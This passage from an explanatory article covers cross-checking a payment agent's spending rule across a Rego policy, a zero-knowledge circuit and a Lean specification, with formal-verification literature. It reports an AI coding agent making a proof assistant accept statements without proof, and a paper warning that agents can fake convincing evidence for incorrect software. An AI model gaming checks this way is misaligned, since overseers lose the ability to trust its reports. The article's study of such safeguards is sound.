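With 400 agreements, the divergence rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 720 Rego comparisons, the upper limit is about 0.42 per cent. At a rate of 0.75 per cent, a firm making 300 payments a day would have about two disputed payments daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 agreements in a row.

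The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the conversations are not independent. Many are rewordings of the same few requests, and the same public attack prompts recur because there were few of them.

More importantly, the figure applies only to conversations from that generator. If a payment generator produced only whole amounts from 1 to 9,999 euros, the original Rego policy and the original circuit could give the same result a billion times, and the test would still miss every divergence in the tables above. Four hundred well-chosen cases can therefore be better evidence than a million carelessly chosen ones, though no formula converts the quality of the choice into a confidence level.

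### A wallet project with four versions of one rule

The repository *proof* contains a more demanding example, although it isn't an AI system. The system is meant to return cryptocurrency to people whose wallet provider leaked the signing keys for about 8,800 credentials. The thieves have those keys but not the master seeds from which the wallets derived them, so an owner can claim the money with a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the seed.

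The developers wrote the rule for a valid claim four times: as an English specification, as a circuit with about 3.45 million constraints, as a contract that runs on the Cardano blockchain, and as a Lean model with proofs about the contract's decisions. A separate document lists the places where the four could disagree.

Some safeguards deal with the input domain. The circuit and the contract both encode the amount owed as exactly 553 bytes, with the assets sorted and the unused space filled. The contract itself also computes the proof's public input from already trusted data. If the two encodings differed by one byte, the contract would reject every honest claim, but the mismatch couldn't release money to the wrong person.

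The developers also compare parts of the circuit with reference programs and test each of several properties on hundreds of random cases. On Cardano's test network, the contract paid out on a real proof and rejected the same proof after the developers changed one byte. It also rejected claims with the wrong amount or destination.

Keeping the versions consistent can take extra work even when a change is small. When the developers later added a rule that recovered money may never go back to the compromised credential, they had to write and test it in both the circuit and the contract. The rule added only 84 constraints to the circuit, but the old proving keys no longer worked, so the developers had to generate new ones and redeploy the contract.

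A gap remains between the four versions because nobody has proved that the circuit's constraints express the rule. The Lean proofs cover the contract's decisions and assume that the cryptographic check works. Closing the gap would require proofs about the circuit's hashing and signature arithmetic, which the developers list as unfinished work. For now, the link between the circuit and the specification depends on tests. The project has handled only test money, and a single operator generated its keys, so that operator could have kept the secrets needed to forge proofs.

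### Proving that a circuit meets its specification

A proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on choosing a good sample. Coglio and colleagues divide a circuit's correctness into soundness and completeness. A circuit is sound if every solution to its constraints satisfies the specification, and complete if every case that satisfies the specification has a solution.

For the repaired payment circuit, both proofs are short enough to do by hand.

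**Soundness.** Suppose some values satisfy the constraints. Then r, s and h are each 0 or 1, and r(s + h − sh) = 1, so r is 1 and at least one of s and h is 1. If h is 1, the recipient is approved and a human approval is on record, so the rule permits the payment. If s is 1, the 14-bit check puts 10,000 − a between 0 and 16,383, so a lies between −6,383 and 10,000. The range check on the amount excludes negative amounts, because the field stores them as very large numbers. The amount is therefore at most 10,000, and the rule permits the payment.

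**Completeness.** Suppose the rule permits a payment in the domain. If the amount is at most 10,000, setting s to 1 and using the bits of 10,000 − a satisfies the constraints. If the amount is larger, a human approval must be on record, so s and all the bits can be 0. In both cases w is the inverse of a.

Without the range check, the circuit's soundness proof fails at the step that excludes negative amounts. A payment of −1 is a counterexample, and it is the payment on which Rego and the circuit agreed.

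Completeness is necessary because soundness only rules out false proofs. A circuit with no solutions is sound, but the firm can't prove anything with it. Restricting the amount itself to 14 bits would also leave the payment circuit sound but incomplete.

Small circuits can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Coglio, McCarthy and colleagues give the example of division in *Compositional Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits*. The equation y × z = x is not enough to show that z is x divided by y, because every z satisfies it when x and y are both 0. The correct circuit uses an extra value w and two equations, y × w = 1 and x × w = z, which have no solution when y is 0.

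The 2023 work found two faults of this kind in snarkVM, the proof software of the Aleo blockchain. First, the circuit that splits a number into bits didn't require the bits to represent a number below the prime. With a prime of 13 and four bits, for example, 0 could be either 0000 or 1101, because 1101 is 13 in binary, which equals 0 in that field. The other fault allowed either of two values for a square root. The developers fixed both before the blockchain launched.

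These proofs apply to the constraints that Coglio and colleagues exported into their proof assistant. The researchers acknowledge that a mistake in the export could lead them to verify a different circuit from the real one. They planned to remove this risk by checking the constraints inside the zero-knowledge proof.

Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes the same kind of work on much larger systems, including Pico, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. For each processor instruction covered, Nethermind wrote a short list of its effects. Addition, for instance, reads two registers, writes their sum to a third and moves on to the next instruction. One proof shows that the list matches the processor's official specification, and another shows that the circuit has the effects on the list. The export software records which version of the code it read, to reduce the risk of checking the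 wrong circuit.

If the payment firm ran its Rego engine inside such a machine, these proofs would cover the machine's instructions but not the engine or the policy.

Hirai (2025), in *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits*, tried seven frameworks for such proofs, one of which he develops himself. Two had only small public examples. The other five had been applied to useful components such as hash functions or single processor instructions, but none had a public proof about the execution of whole programs. He also asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to verify two small circuits. It verified both in three of the frameworks, and he estimates that it made him a hundred times faster in one of them. In another framework, it made the proof assistant accept some statements without proof, and he had to step in.

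Those trials are about a year old, and AI agents have since done more of this work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified software for checking the answers of automatic solvers, with no human review of the code. The paper warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and its design protects the specifications from the agents. At the payment firm, an agent might therefore write the circuit and the proof, but it shouldn't be able to edit the Lean rule that the proof is about.

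### Whether any AI system compares all three

No published AI system appears to run the same inputs through a policy engine, an arithmetic circuit and a formal specification and compare the verdicts, though a company could have built one privately. The closest published systems each leave out at least one part.

C-Trace has a Rego policy and a formal specification but no circuit. Aegis turns policies into circuits, but Adapala and Alugubelly leave formal proofs about particular circuits out of scope. Gabbay starts from a logical formula and assumes a trusted chain of compilers to turn it into equations.

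Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández publish a table of the differences between their mathematical model of authorisation and their working circuit. For example, their gateway, rather than the circuit, prevents an agent from reusing an old proof. The table is useful and unusually candid, but it covers only the differences that the researchers noticed.

The gap may matter less than it seems, because few firms need all three versions. If no insurer demanded zero-knowledge proofs, the payment firm could drop the circuit, compare only its Rego policy with its Lean specification, and still find the problem with negative amounts.

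### One source for every target

The firm could avoid most of these comparisons by writing the rule once and generating every version from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI systems in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*. Their compiler reads one policy file and produces settings for the gateway that chooses a language model, decision steps for an agent's workflow, checks on its tool calls, and network rules for the servers.

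Their main argument is that separately maintained copies of a rule can drift apart. Suppose three teams each maintain a filter that blocks messages with a "jailbreak" score above 0.8. The score estimates whether someone is trying to bypass the model's safety rules. The company lowers the threshold to 0.75, but only two teams make the change. The third filter keeps the old threshold, and nothing reports an error. If all three filters are compiled from one source file, a single edit changes them all when someone recompiles it.

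Before it produces anything, the compiler checks that:

- every input leads to a decision
- no two branches apply to the same input, for the kinds of condition where it can work this out
- no branch is unreachable
- every name refers to something that exists
- every output carries the same fingerprint of the source file

Matching fingerprints show that the outputs came from the same file, but not that the compiler translated it correctly. They would still match if the part of the compiler that writes tool checks produced "less than" where the source has "at most". The compiler can also turn example cases into tests. For one workflow system these tests run the generated workflow, but for another they only inspect the generated settings.

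The outputs can also differ because the target systems differ. The policy language can adjust the scores of competing signals so that at most one counts. The compiler includes this adjustment in the workflow steps, but Chen and colleagues mark it as not applicable to the other agent platform they tried. A policy that relies on the adjustment may therefore behave differently in the workflow than on that platform.

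The same adjustment shows how a mistake in a source can spread. If two signals tie, each scores exactly one half, but the rule requires a score *above* one half. Neither signal counts, so the request falls through to the default, which may not be what the administrator intended. This is the "at most" problem again, and the compiler would copy it into every output that uses the adjustment.

Chen and colleagues call their work a position paper. Only the part that chooses a language model runs in production, and they tested the other parts as prototypes. They note that the compiler can't check whether a score is right, so a jailbreak scored 0.05 would pass every filter.

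Other projects generate a single target. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which translates its own policy language into Rego and checks the syntax during translation.

ERC-8354 requires one fixed circuit that can interpret any set of rules, rather than a new circuit for each policy. The circuit takes the current rules as private data. When the rules change, the circuit and its keys stay the same, so an operator who updates the rules every week doesn't have to install a new verifier each time. The proof is slower, because the circuit has to handle every policy that someone might write. With this design, the wallet developers might have added their rule about destinations without generating new keys.

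This project's descriptions of its sample implementation differ. A note of 5 August on its discussion page, *ERC-8354* (2026), reports that the implementation proves a compiled circuit, although the draft requires an interpreter. The draft now describes the sample circuit as a fixed one that takes the rules as private data. The developers may have replaced the circuit since the note, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

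| Mistake | Separately written versions | Versions generated from one source |
|---|---|---|
| One team misses a change to the limit | The comparison finds it, if it tests the right amounts | Can't happen if everyone recompiles and deploys |
| A programmer writes "less than" in one version | The comparison finds it at 10,000 euros | All versions get the error and agree |
| The compiler mistranslates the rule for one target | Doesn't arise | Only a comparison of verdicts finds it |
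| Everyone misreads the written rule | All versions agree | All versions agree |

The firm could combine the two approaches by generating the Rego policy and the circuit from one source, then asking someone who hasn't seen that source to write the Lean specification from the catalogue entry. Comparing both generated versions with the specification would expose a mistake in the source or the compiler. The firm would also have two texts to maintain instead of three. For a rule as short as `pay-1`, though, building a compiler would take far longer than writing the rule three times.

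### Misreadings that every version shares

The last row of the table describes the hardest problem. If the Rego programmer, the cryptographer and the Lean author all read human approval as a general override, the pipeline will report agreement while the agent pays unapproved recipients. A proof that the circuit meets the specification would also succeed.

Having different people write the Rego policy, the circuit and the specification gives some protection against shared mistakes, but they may all work from the same badly worded sentence or ask the same colleague what it means. The protection is weaker still if one language model writes all three, because it might repeat the same misunderstanding in each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes the right standard: the written policy and the formal one should give the same decision in every situation the system can reach. It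 also observes that existing methods usually leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

Kahani and colleagues took a useful step towards an outside check. They gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles, but not the team's rules or code, and asked it to judge 251 conversations that the team's own test had marked as violations. The model agreed in 88 per cent of cases overall.

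| Principle | Agreement with the language model |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Data minimisation | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |

Most of the disagreements about consent were over when using a customer-support channel for another purpose requires fresh consent. Kahani and colleagues describe their policy as "one reasonable reading" of the law. Comparing their three versions could not have revealed this difficulty, because all three use the same reading. The language model isn't an authority on the GDPR either, so a low score can show where to ask a lawyer but can't establish which reading is correct.

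Before anyone writes code for the payment rule, the finance manager who owns it could fill in the eight-row decision table herself, without seeing a formula. Her table becomes another target in the pipeline. She is more likely to notice a misreading in a concrete case than in a general sentence. For example, the question "Should the agent pay 500 euros to a supplier who isn't on the list, if you have approved the payment?" has a plain answer, which distinguishes the intended rule from the override.
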